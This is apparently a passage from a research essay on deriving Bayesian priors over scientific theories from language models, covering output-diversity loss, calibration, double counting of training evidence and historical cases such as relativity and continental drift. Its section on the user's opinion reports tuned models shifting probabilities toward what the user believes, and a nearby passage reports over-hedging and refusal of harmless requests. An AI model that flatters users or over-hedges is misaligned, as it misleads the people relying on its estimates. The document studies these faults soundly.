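A prior should spread probability across the alternatives as well as be calibrated, and instruction tuning often removes that spread. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. On some tasks, the log-probability gap between the top two options was so large that recovering a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, but the provider's maximum is 2.

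To find where this mismatch arises, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every training stage. They measured the gap between the model's answers and the requested distribution as the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. The gap was 24% for the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after training on preferences and 44% after training on checkable rewards. Extra training alone doesn't widen the gap. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, had a gap of 17%, close to its base model's 20%, while the instruction-tuned version had a gap of 54%.

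How much output variety a model loses depends on how it is post-trained. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that models trained to reason lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, while ordinary instruction-tuned models lost most of theirs during preference training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model kept a median of 94% of the variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs instead vary too much.

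Asking for the whole distribution in one call helps, as it did with the travel destinations. GPT-4o described the 70/30 split correctly, but the prompt had just stated it. A better test used 100 survey questions with known public answers. One request for the distribution was off by 22%, while pooled answers from simulated respondents were off by 46%.

Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling prompts a model for, say, five responses with their probabilities. It increased variety in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers in one prompt works about as well. With either method, someone building a prior can at most recover how common each theory is in text.

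Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead. Their method, *Spectrum Tuning*, trains a base model on part of a collection of more than 90 tasks with many acceptable answers, such as survey responses from different people. On 22 other tasks with checkable answers, they counted the distinct valid answers each model produced in 100 attempts. The counts here are averages over three model families.

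| Model | Task description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 49.2 |

With only a description, base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time. With examples, they easily beat the instruction-tuned models.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that ordinary tuning makes models worse at adjusting to examples in the prompt when the examples should change the answer. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. One explanation they suggest is that tuning creates very strong priors. If so, a tuned model would start with its probability spread too narrowly and update too little on the data.

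### The user's opinion and sensitive topics

Tuned models can also shift a probability towards whatever the user seems to think. *BASIL* (2025) measures this by asking about a claim with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's, then with the user's. Suppose a model gives the bacterial theory of ulcers 20% with no opinion, 33% when a colleague believes it and 67% when the user does. The colleague's opinion doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, a shift of one bit, which could be reasonable if the colleague treats ulcers. Replacing the colleague with the user quadruples the odds to 2:1, a further shift of two bits, which is flattery unless the user knows more than the colleague.

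*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as ordinary updating that goes too far, because the model's answers shift more when the source appears more reliable. It also warns that agreeing with a user's facts and overpraising a user's work may be separate faults, so fixing one may not fix the other. A scientist who asks a model to rate her own theory risks both. It is safer to present the theory in a new conversation as a candidate, without saying that anyone endorses it.

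Caution on sensitive topics distorts a prior differently. The GPT-4 report says that training on human feedback can make a model refuse harmless requests or hedge too much, but it doesn't measure the effect on probabilities. The tilt formula can illustrate that effect. Suppose a base model, asked whether a common painkiller causes a rare birth defect, answers "yes" 30% of the time, answers "no" 60%, and hedges 10%. If hedging earns 2 extra points of reward and β is again 0.5, the tuned model hedges 86% of the time.

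A builder who scores a hedge as "50%" would then get a prior close to even. Comparing only "yes" with "no" still gives odds of 1 to 2, as in the base model, but only if the reward treats the two answers alike. If raters dislike "yes" in particular, the ratio changes too, and the change can't be seen in the output.

### Reasoning before the answer

Studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, and attributes this to behaviors such as trying alternatives and backtracking. But Hobor and colleagues cite work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets left confidence high while accuracy fell sharply.

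Part of the trouble is the right-or-wrong reward used in training. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 40% chance, a model earns 0.6 on average by always giving the first answer, but only 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) by giving each answer as often as it is likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that such rewards encourage overconfident guessing. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training of this kind raised the calibration error of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics from 0.312 to 0.362.

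How the probability is read from the model also matters. Once a model has written an argument for bacteria, the word "bacteria" is almost certain to follow, so its token probability mostly reflects that argument. A builder should instead use the answer's total probability over all possible lines of reasoning, which repeated samples can estimate. If seven runs out of ten end in "bacteria", each with a token probability of 99%, the better estimate is about 70%. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, is consistent with this. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities, but it improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 comparisons. Agreement can still understate how likely an answer is to be right. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason about school mathematics, the most common answer was almost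 always right but often had only a small lead.

For theories, I would guess the risk of overconfidence is greatest when a model settles on the popular explanation in its first line and then only adds reasoning that supports it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that in this case confidence rises with every added line while the chance of being right stays the same. This result applies to an idealised model that never revises its first answer, which real models sometimes do.

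### Which model to use, and which ones are available

A base model is the better source if the builder wants many varied candidates and can supply good examples. But it continues fiction, satire and old textbooks as readily as current textbooks, and it is bad at stating probabilities as percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B had a calibration error of 4 points when they read the probability it assigned to the word "true", and 52 points when they asked it for a percentage.

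An instruction-tuned model answers the question asked and repeats fewer myths than a base model. GPT-4 scored much higher on TruthfulQA after OpenAI trained it on human feedback, though OpenAI did not check whether that training data included the benchmark. But developers seldom publish the rewards or β, so someone building a prior can't divide out the tilt that tuning gives the base model's probabilities.

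With both versions of a model, a builder can at least measure it:

reward difference / β = log(tuned odds) − log(base odds)

If the base model favors stress by 32 to 1 and the tuned one favors bacteria by 2 to 1, tuning moved the odds by a factor of 64, or six bits. The calculation is exact only at the optimum, and it doesn't show whether raters preferred the bacterial answer because they had read a current textbook or because they liked its tone. Six bits is more evidence than most single studies provide, so anyone building a prior from the tuned model should want to know what caused the shift.

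For the strongest models this comparison is usually impossible, because leading developers rarely release the base version. Sorensen and colleagues note that access is restricted for many proprietary models. Token probabilities are also often hidden or cut off. Jang and colleagues could see only the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o, so a theory whose first word ranked 21st would have had no visible probability. Researchers are left with stated probabilities and repeated samples, which reflect any bias in the tuned model. Apart from OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4, the comparisons here of models before and after tuning all come from open models, and outsiders can't check how much calibration the leading closed models have lost.

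## Counting the same evidence twice

Base models and tuned models have the same problem with a well-known theory, which is that their training text usually includes the evidence for it. A model that has read three studies of ulcers and taken them into account can't supply a prior for the bacterial theory any more. What it supplies is close to a posterior. If a builder then runs the same three studies through Bayes' rule, they count twice:

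odds the model reports = prior odds × likelihood ratio

odds after updating again = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)²

In the ulcer example, the odds started at 1,000 to 1 against theory B (bacteria), and each study was four times as probable under B as under A (stress and acid). Three studies multiply the odds by 64, so the correct posterior odds are 64 to 1,000, or about 16 to 1 against B. Suppose the model's odds already reflect all three studies correctly, at 64 to 1,000. If a builder mistakes these odds for a prior and multiplies by 64 again, the result is 4,096 to 1,000, or about 4 to 1 in favor of B. The second multiplication raises the probability of B from 6% to 80%, although it adds no new evidence.

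Counting evidence twice creates an error of as many bits as the evidence itself provides, so the error is largest for the theories that people have studied most. The error is also hard to notice. Data usually favor the true theory, so double counting tends to make a system look better than it is on old questions with known answers.

A real model is unlikely to give the studies exactly the right weight in training. The table shows what happens if it gives them too much or too little. The correct answer is 16 to 1 against in every case.

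| Weight the studies got in training | Odds the model reports | Odds after updating on them again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 to 1 against | 16 to 1 against |
| Half | 125 to 1 against | 2 to 1 against |
| Full | 16 to 1 against | 4 to 1 for |
| One and a half times | 2 to 1 against | 33 to 1 for |

The last row could happen if news stories and reviews kept repeating the three studies.

### Why subtracting the old data is hard

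A builder could in principle recover the prior by dividing the model's odds by 64, but this works only for the row marked "full", and nobody knows which row describes a given model.

The model was also trained on reviews that cite the three papers, guidelines that tell doctors to prescribe antibiotics, and textbooks that state that bacteria cause most ulcers. The textbook statement reflects the three studies and all the later ones without naming any of them. Suppose a current model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for theory B. Dividing by 64 leaves about 16 to 1 for B, which is still 14 bits away from the example's starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against B. Some of those 14 bits come from other studies, which may also be in the builder's files, and some may come from repetition.

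The cleanest way to measure a text's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) did this for 50 passages, retraining a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 separately for each one. This is infeasible for a leading model. Each run also removed only one exact passage and left the same names and phrases elsewhere in the training text. Removing the three ulcer papers this way would leave all the reviews in place.

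Tiwari and colleagues propose a test that takes less computation than retraining. It compares the probability of a passage's ending after its real beginning with the ending's average probability after random beginnings. Its results correlated at 0.71 with those from retraining. When they applied the test to two families of open models, 55% to 90% of the passages that an older method would label as memorized had endings that were probable even without their real beginnings. A model may therefore be able to recite a sentence it never memorized. The reverse problem matters more for a prior, because a model can absorb a study's conclusion without being able to recite a line of the study. Neither test measures how much a text changed the model's odds on a theory.

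### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers have been arguing about a related puzzle since Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised what they now call the problem of old evidence. Its standard example is the planet Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun moves forward slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers knew this long before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains it. Physicists regard this as some of the best early evidence for the theory. But a reasoner who is already certain of the data E has P(E) = 1, and then Bayes' rule gives

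P(theory | E) = P(theory)

so the data can't support the theory at all. As Ellery Eells puts the difficulty, Bayesian theory seems to imply that known evidence cannot support a newly invented theory.

Daniel Garber attributed the problem of old evidence to the assumption that a Bayesian reasoner already knows every logical consequence of every theory, which real scientists don't. On his account, Einstein became more confident in general relativity because he discovered that it entails Mercury's motion. A reasoner can be uncertain about that entailment even when the motion itself is certain.

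Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, objects that this makes a fact of pure mathematics confirm a theory of physics, while physicists say the planet's motion confirmed it. The discovery may have raised Einstein's confidence, but a cause of belief isn't the same as evidence (a drug could also make someone more confident in general relativity). Howson instead uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. Mercury's motion was very probable under general relativity and very improbable under its rival, so the likelihood ratio is large, and it doesn't matter when anyone learned of the motion. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, also holds that Glymour made an elementary error.

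In the philosophers' problem of old evidence, a reasoner who already knows the data gets no support for a theory by updating on it. A careless builder who uses a language model's probabilities as a prior, then updates on data the model was trained on, counts that data twice. The data should count once, and both errors arise because the supposed prior already includes it.

The likelihood-ratio answer therefore solves only half of the builder's problem. It gives the three ulcer studies a factor of 64 whether or not anyone has read them, but it also needs prior odds that leave those studies out. A philosopher can stipulate such odds, but a builder has to get them from a model already trained on the studies. Error Statistics' *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) recounts Howson's earlier answer, subtracting the data from what the reasoner knows, which runs into the difficulties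 above.

Howson now prefers to base priors on qualities such as simplicity and how well a theory unifies different facts. He accepts that these give a rough ordering of theories rather than exact numbers, and argues that a rough ordering is enough when the evidence is as strong as that from Mercury's motion. Six bits of evidence from three studies is weaker than that, so his argument doesn't cover it.

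Garber's idea may still describe one real situation. A model's training text could include the data but not the theory that explains them, because nobody had proposed it yet. The data can then have done little to raise the model's probability for that theory, so updating on them would be mostly legitimate. If so, double counting should be mildest for new theories and worst for famous theories with famous data. This is a conjecture that would be worth testing.

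### Remembered data and general knowledge

Zou and Liu's study of regression priors is the most careful attempt to separate a model's memory of a dataset from its general knowledge. They had models guess how strongly each feature affects an outcome, updated each prior on small samples, often 20 cases, and compared the predictions with those from standard priors centered on no effect.

Without feature names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a neutral default. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that supplied most of the results, guessed zero or nearly zero for every feature on all 28 problems. When Zou and Liu told Flash-Lite not to answer zero, it got the direction of the effect right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. This control can't show whether the names led the models to recall the dataset or to draw on an understanding of the subject.

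The second control used 1,434 house sales in New York City from May and June 2026, after the model's training cutoff. With 20 sales to learn from, the model's prior reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard prior. The advantage shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. It came mainly from unusual houses, and the two priors did equally well on houses similar to those in the sample. The model can't have memorized these sales, but it could have learned from older ones that larger houses cost more. A prior is meant to include such knowledge, and this becomes double counting only if the builder also updates on the older sales.

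A third control gave the columns neutral names and shuffled their descriptions. In all 20 shuffles, the model's guesses followed the descriptions, and a prior obtained this way made predictions 10% worse than a standard prior did. But when the columns kept their real names and only the descriptions changed, the guesses barely moved on 17 of 28 problems. Editing the descriptions to check for memory may therefore change nothing that the model relies on.

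The best evidence that the model does more than recall comes from three problems that Zou and Liu generated from known formulas, including one for the loss of pressure in a pipe. The prompt described the setting without the formula, and the resulting coefficients had never appeared in any text. The model got the direction of every real effect right and gave exactly zero to every irrelevant variable, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. For theories, the equivalent might be a model that can tell which causes matter but not how much they matter.

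Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), whose *AutoElicit* is a similar method for getting regression priors from language models, tested directly for memorized records. They gave GPT-3.5 the column names and first few rows of four public medical datasets and asked it to continue. They then counted the character changes needed to correct its answer, as a share of the text's length. The score was 0, a perfect copy, for the heart disease and breast cancer data, about 0.2 for the other two, and 0.7 for a dataset they had made up. Given ten rows from the middle of a file, the model never reproduced the next row exactly.

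Capstick and colleagues conclude that memorized rows probably had little effect on their priors, because they asked the model only about features. That is reasonable for rows, but Zou and Liu point out that public datasets like these appear in hundreds of tutorials that also give the direction of each effect. A model could remember those directions without remembering any patient's data.

In an older method, a language model invents example patients, and the builder adds them to the real ones. This method did surprisingly well on two of the public tasks but worse than an uninformative prior on both tasks that no model had seen. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model was reproducing real patients from the public files. If so, the same patients entered the analysis twice, once from the model's memory and once from the dataset.

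Their own method did better on a private dataset of urinary infections, with 371 labelled days from 78 people with dementia. The priors from all three models beat an uninformative one at every sample size, and one of them would have reached the same accuracy about 220 days earlier in the study. This is good evidence that the priors' advantage doesn't depend on memorized rows. But the team had published findings from the same project in 2024, so a newer model could have been trained on the conclusions without the private records.

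### Twenty answers that count as one

Double counting can also happen when no data are involved, if a builder asks for the prior many times and treats the answers as separate opinions. The standard formula for estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote from earlier statistical work, is

number of independent estimates = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

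where k is the number of estimates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 20 draws and a correlation of 0.95, about the middle of the range that Zou and Liu found, the formula gives 20 / 19.05, or about 1.05 independent estimates. That explains why averaging 20 draws gained them nothing.

Multiplying the 20 priors together can cause severe overconfidence. On a diabetes dataset, the resulting 90% intervals contained the true coefficient 76% of the time with one draw and 10% with 20. On Californian house prices, coverage fell from 42% to zero. Averaging the distributions instead avoids this, because the spread doesn't shrink as draws accumulate. AutoElicit averages the distributions from its 100 rewordings of the prompt.

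Models from different companies shared the mistake of reporting each feature's effect alone. When Zou and Liu removed that component from the errors, the correlation between the models' errors fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. Two models might therefore provide more evidence than one if they avoided this mistake, but neither better prompts nor algebra fixed it.

Reports that a model reads can overlap in the same way, and a common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on 2,976 invented cases, each with a yes-or-no question and six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report was right 65% of the time. What varied was how far reports from one source shared their errors, so that the correct weight of three agreeing reports ranged from three independent reports down to one:

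| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

Counting each source once is right only in the last row. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly in all 744 cases, and their probabilities were typically about 21 percentage points off. Without the instruction, they were almost exactly right. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

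The prompts stated how strongly the reports depended on each other, which no collection of scientific papers does. Still, the experiment shows that a blanket rule against double counting can throw away real evidence. For example, three ulcer trials from the same hospital provide more evidence than one trial but less than three independent trials.

### Letting the data set the prior's weight

If nobody can tell how good a model's prior is, the data can help to decide how much weight it gets. Zou and Liu kept the model's best guesses and ignored its stated uncertainty. They chose the spread of the prior that made the observed data most probable. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features, this comes to

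spread² = average squared gap between the data's estimates and the model's guesses − the part of the gap due to noise

with zero as the minimum. Suppose the noise accounts for 0.05. If the average squared gap is 0.25, the squared spread is 0.20, and the final estimate moves 80% of the way from the model's guess to the data. If the gap is only 0.06, the squared spread is 0.01, and the estimate moves just 17% of the way.

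They tested this on a problem with random coefficients, where the model's guesses were bound to mislead. With 20 cases, wrong guesses did about a quarter as much harm as when they trusted the model's own spread. Where the guesses were good, the model's own spread did 0.5% to 2.5% better.

This remedy also uses the data twice, once to choose the spread and once to update, which may be part of the reason its intervals were so narrow. Its 90% intervals contained between 33% and 71% of the coefficients. The method is fairly safe for predictions but unsafe for statements of confidence, such as the probability of a theory.

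Another option is to mix the model's prior with a neutral one and let the evidence shift weight between them. Zou and Liu compared this with a yes-or-no rule that used the model's guesses when they were closer to the data's estimates than zero was. Across 40 combinations of outside dataset and sample size, the mixture's error was at most 7.5% above that of the best available prior, while the yes-or-no rule was up to 13.9% worse. On an air-quality dataset, the rule used a harmful prior every time.

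Without either safeguard, the model's prior reduced error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six of the 18 outside problems and raised it by 8.8% to 57% on four. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated. All of these problems are regressions with at most ten features, so the percentages are weak evidence about rival theories, but the losses were larger than the gains, which is a good reason not to give a language model's prior full weight in an analysis.

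### A prior that stays the same during a search

The opposite fault is to leave out evidence that should be in the prior. AutoDiscovery, the system that searches for results that shift a model's belief, elicits the model's prior on each new hypothesis without including earlier findings. Suppose the system finds that antibiotics heal ulcers in men, and the model's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The system then tests the same claim in women. The first result makes the second likely, but the model's prior is still 0.2, so the system records another big surprise.

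In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts in neuroscience and social science to judge 50 of the system's hypotheses in each field, each shown with the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. Among the hypotheses that had surprised the model, the experts judged that earlier findings already substantially implied 13 of 44 in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). These samples are small, so the true rates could be quite different. The appendix that should describe the study was blank in the June 2026 version of the paper.

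Their fix is to show the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. In runs of 200 hypotheses, this removed 53.5% of the original surprises but added new ones equal to 16% of the original number, for a net fall of about 37.5%. The new surprises presumably arose where an earlier finding was misleading. Showing the model every earlier finding worked slightly less well and, in longer runs, used over eight times as many tokens.

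Measuring surprise against the updated prior improved the search only when Agarwal and colleagues also made the system skip hypotheses that earlier findings had settled, discard near-duplicates and prefer unfamiliar hypotheses. With those changes, the system found about 31% more results that were still surprising given everything found before.

Updating the prior during a search can bring back double counting. All the hypotheses in one run concern the same dataset, so the finding about men and a later finding about all patients both use data from the same men. A system can use the first finding to predict the second, but if it multiplies the updated prior by the second finding's full likelihood ratio, it counts the men twice. To avoid this, it has to record which patients each result came from.

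### Keeping the data out of the prior

Builders have four main ways to make sure that a model hasn't already seen the evidence.

| Defence | What it keeps out | What can still get in | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from after the training cutoff | The data and everything written about them | Earlier evidence, which belongs in a prior | Waiting for new data, again for every new model |
| A model trained only on old text | Everything written after a chosen date | Later text with the wrong date | Training a separate model |
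| Private data | Individual records | Published conclusions from the same project | Outsiders can't easily check the result |
| Removing names | Nearly everything the model knows about the subject | Clues in the numbers themselves | The prior disappears too |

Data from after the cutoff are the best choice when they exist, provided that the model can't search the web and the new paper doesn't reanalyse old patients. A model trained only on old text is the only option in the table that allows a fair test on evidence that scientists have had for decades. Private data protect against memorized rows, which seem to be the smaller danger. Removing names works as a diagnostic, since a prior that doesn't change without them can't depend on the subject. But it is useless for getting a prior over theories, because "substance 1 causes condition 2" is hardly a hypothesis.

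When none of these is possible, a builder can at least calculate both extremes. Suppose the model gives odds of 16 to 1 against the bacterial theory, and the three studies are older than its cutoff. If the model fully accounted for them, the odds remain 16 to 1 against. If it ignored them, the odds become 4 to 1 in favor. A fourth study, published after the cutoff, multiplies the odds in favor by four in both cases, giving 4 to 1 against and 16 to 1 in favor. New studies don't narrow the six-bit gap between the extremes, but three more like the fourth would bring even the lower figure to 16 to 1 in favor.

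## Whether a prior learned from text would have resisted past scientific revolutions

In 1911 nearly every physics book treated Newton's law of gravity as settled, and most geology textbooks of the 1920s treated the continents as fixed. A model trained on such text would have ranked general relativity or continental drift far below the accepted view, just as one trained on old medical books would have favored the stress theory of ulcers. A small real example is wal.sh's *presci-6L256d*, which has 17.7 million parameters and was trained on text that stops at 1543, the year Copernicus published his Sun-centred system. It generates text that presents a geocentric cosmos and humoral medicine as fact.

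So the prior on the true theory would have been low, but enough evidence can overcome any prior above zero.

### What a low prior costs

Suppose a system predicts each new result by averaging the predictions of all the theories on its list, weighted by their current probabilities. If T is the true theory, the probability the system gives to the whole run of data is

M(data) = Σ_h P(h) × P(data | h) ≥ P(T) × P(data | T)

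because the sum includes T's own term and the other terms can't be negative. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1 / M(data)) − log₂(1 / P(data | T)) ≤ log₂(1 / P(T))

The left side is the system's total excess prediction loss, which is how many more bits it loses than someone who knew T from the start. This total can never exceed the base-2 log of one over T's prior, however long the data go on. If the prior odds against T are 1,000 to 1, the total is at most ten bits, and if they are a million to one, it is at most twenty.

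The same logarithm governs how many studies it takes to bring the theory level with its rival.

| Prior odds against | Bits to make up | Studies at 4 to 1 each | Studies at 0.1 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| A million to 1 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| A trillion to 1 | 40 | 20 | 400 |

A prior that is a billion times too low only quadruples the number of studies needed (first row versus last). This is the best argument that a text-based prior would only have delayed the acceptance of new theories. It assumes that the system updates correctly, which usually requires doing the arithmetic outside the model.

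The bound also limits bad predictions, not the number of years the system can favor a wrong theory. If two theories predict the same results for every experiment that anyone runs, the system can favor the wrong one indefinitely without making worse predictions.

### When the prior also picks the experiments

A decisive experiment between a theory with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and its rival is expected to yield only 0.011 bits of information, because the experimenter is already almost sure of the answer. A decisive trial of two acid-reducing drugs that look equally good yields a full bit. A system that picks experiments by expected information would score the drug trial about 88 times as high. It could run drug trials for decades before anyone looked for bacteria, without breaking the rules of probability.

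Language models add a bias of their own, toward tests that fit their current guess. In a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, which obeyed a hidden rule, and proposed other triples to find the rule. Many proposed only triples that fitted their current guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version with eleven language-model setups, each playing 80 games of up to 45 turns. The setups that more often proposed triples contradicting their guess found the rule more often. Asking reasoning models to think in opposites, or to track a rule and its complement together, raised their average success from 42% to 56%.

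Reasoning alone didn't remove the habit. With reasoning switched on, all three Qwen3 models solved more games but tested against their own guess less often. The game somewhat favors such tests because most of its hidden rules were broad. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can also refute it. The models tested are also mostly from 2024 and 2025. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 73% of the rules without the advice and gained only five points from it.

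The bound does not protect a theory that nobody proposes. Missing vocabulary is a milder problem. A physicist in 1911 could have described curved spacetime in the words of the time, but the description would have been long. If it took 200 extra tokens at 3 bits each, the theory would be 600 bits behind in raw text probability.

### Mercury and the hidden planet

How low should the prior on general relativity have been? In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported an unexplained part of Mercury's motion and suggested that unseen matter near the Sun caused it. Astronomers came to call the supposed planet Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because thirteen years earlier Le Verrier had explained oddities in Uranus's orbit by a hidden planet, and astronomers had then found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. When eclipse searches found no Vulcan, Hugo von Seeliger proposed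 in 1906 that the gravity of a thin dust cloud was responsible.

Einstein showed in November 1915 that his new theory predicts that Mercury's perihelion advances an extra 43 seconds of arc per century. He quoted the astronomers' figure as 45, give or take 5. The strength of this evidence depends on the rival theory. If we treat the 5 as a standard deviation, Newton's law with no hidden matter misses by nine standard deviations, and the likelihood ratio favors relativity by about 58 bits. If the rival is instead Newton's law plus an unknown amount of dust, which could have produced any figure from 0 to 100 with equal probability, the ratio is about 7 to 1, or just under three bits.

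Three bits of evidence would have lowered a sceptic's odds against relativity only from a million to one to about 125,000 to one. The British eclipse expeditions of 1919 then measured starlight bending by roughly the amount Einstein had predicted, about twice the Newtonian figure, and this time he had given the number in advance. Even so, when the Nobel committee gave Einstein his prize in 1922, it cited his work on the photoelectric effect and not relativity.

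Astronomers were reasonable to keep looking for dust to explain Mercury's orbit before 1915, because no better theory was available. Their caution for a few years afterwards is also defensible. Someone using a text prior that put general relativity twenty bits behind would have accepted it more slowly than they did, and perhaps not until the far more precise tests of the 1960s.

In 1887, Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, many physicists, including Michelson, kept believing in the ether, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to cancel the expected signal. Lorentz's proposal and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity predict the same null result, so the likelihood ratio between them is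 1 and the experiment doesn't change their prior odds. Einstein won physicists over because he derived the contraction from two general principles, while Lorentz had added it to keep the ether theory consistent with the experiment.

### Drifting continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, and expanded the idea into a book in 1915. He pointed to the fit of the coastlines across the Atlantic, to matching rocks on both sides, and to fossils of the same land plants and animals on continents now separated by oceans. Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener objected, with some justification, that light continental rock can't sink into the denser rock below.

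Wegener's theory of continental drift was poorly received, especially in the United States, where most speakers at a 1926 symposium in New York were doubtful or hostile. They had reasons to doubt it. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also believed that measurements showed Greenland moving west by many metres a year, when the true rate is a couple of centimetres.

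Wegener's critics rejected two claims, that continents move and that his proposed forces move them, and were wrong only about the first. Text from the 1920s conflates the two, and a model trained on it would probably do the same. Someone building a prior would be more likely to get a sensible probability by scoring "the continents have moved" separately from any mechanism, since a flaw in the mechanism shouldn't count in full against the movement.

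Support for continental drift also varied by region and was stronger in South Africa, where Alexander du Toit spent years matching the country's rocks to South America's. A prior learned from American and British books would have reflected only part of that support.

What changed most minds was the magnetism of the sea floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued that the magnetic stripes on either side of mid-ocean ridges record new crust spreading outwards, and by the end of the decade most geologists accepted that continents move. Much of the magnetic data came from ocean surveys that nobody had run to test drift. If geologists had collected only the data that their own prior recommended, the wait might have been longer than half a century. Jeffreys, who was also one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, never accepted drift and died in 1989. (He is not the Jefferys who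 wrote on old evidence.)

Wegener's case can mislead because people remember the rejected theories that turned out to be true. Physicists were right to reject N-rays, a supposed new radiation that a French laboratory reported in 1903, and cold fusion in 1989. Suppose that five out of 1,000 theories that contradict expert opinion are true. A prior of 0.5% for each theory is then calibrated, and its average penalty is 0.045 bits per theory. A prior of 10% has an average penalty of 0.17 bits, almost four times as much. But with the 10% prior, each of the five true theories starts 4.5 bits further ahead, which is equivalent to a little over two studies that each favor the theory 4 to 1.

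Someone may still want to test the unlikely theories first, because a true one would be worth so much. That is a reason to fund the experiment, but not to assign the theory a higher probability.

### Kuhn and the Bayesian replies

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of such resistance in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists normally work inside a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions, and treat results that don't fit as puzzles to solve later. Some of them look for a replacement only when these anomalies pile up. Supporters of rival paradigms disagree about what needs explaining, and even about what their words mean, so Kuhn held that no neutral calculation can decide between the paradigms. He also thought the resistance was useful, since scientists who dropped a theory at the first anomaly would never find out how much it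 could explain.

On this view, a language model trained on one period's text would be an accurate record of that period's paradigm and nothing more. Its text probabilities would reflect the old meanings and standards as well as the old conclusions.

Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science, or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990) replied to Kuhn's claim that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently. Salmon put much of this weighing into the prior odds. Two scientists can reasonably start with different odds and must then update them by the same likelihood ratio when they see the data. But Salmon noted that if each side adds assumptions until its theory fits the data, as astronomers did with dust around the Sun, the choice between the theories depends entirely on the priors, including those of the added assumptions.

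John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), conceded more to Kuhn. Bayes' rule has no step for adding a theory that nobody had thought of before. One remedy is to reserve some probability for theories not yet proposed and give each new theory part of it. But the reserve shrinks each time, and after enough additions a new theory starts with too little probability to have a realistic chance.

A language model avoids this problem because it gives some probability to every string, including sentences that nobody has written. A model trained on English text up to 1911 would have given some probability to a statement of general relativity before Einstein thought of the theory. It is harder to tell whether that probability would have been useful, but a few groups can now begin to measure this.

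### Models trained only on old text

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompting a modern model to behave as if its training cutoff were earlier doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. Researchers have therefore trained "vintage" models from scratch.

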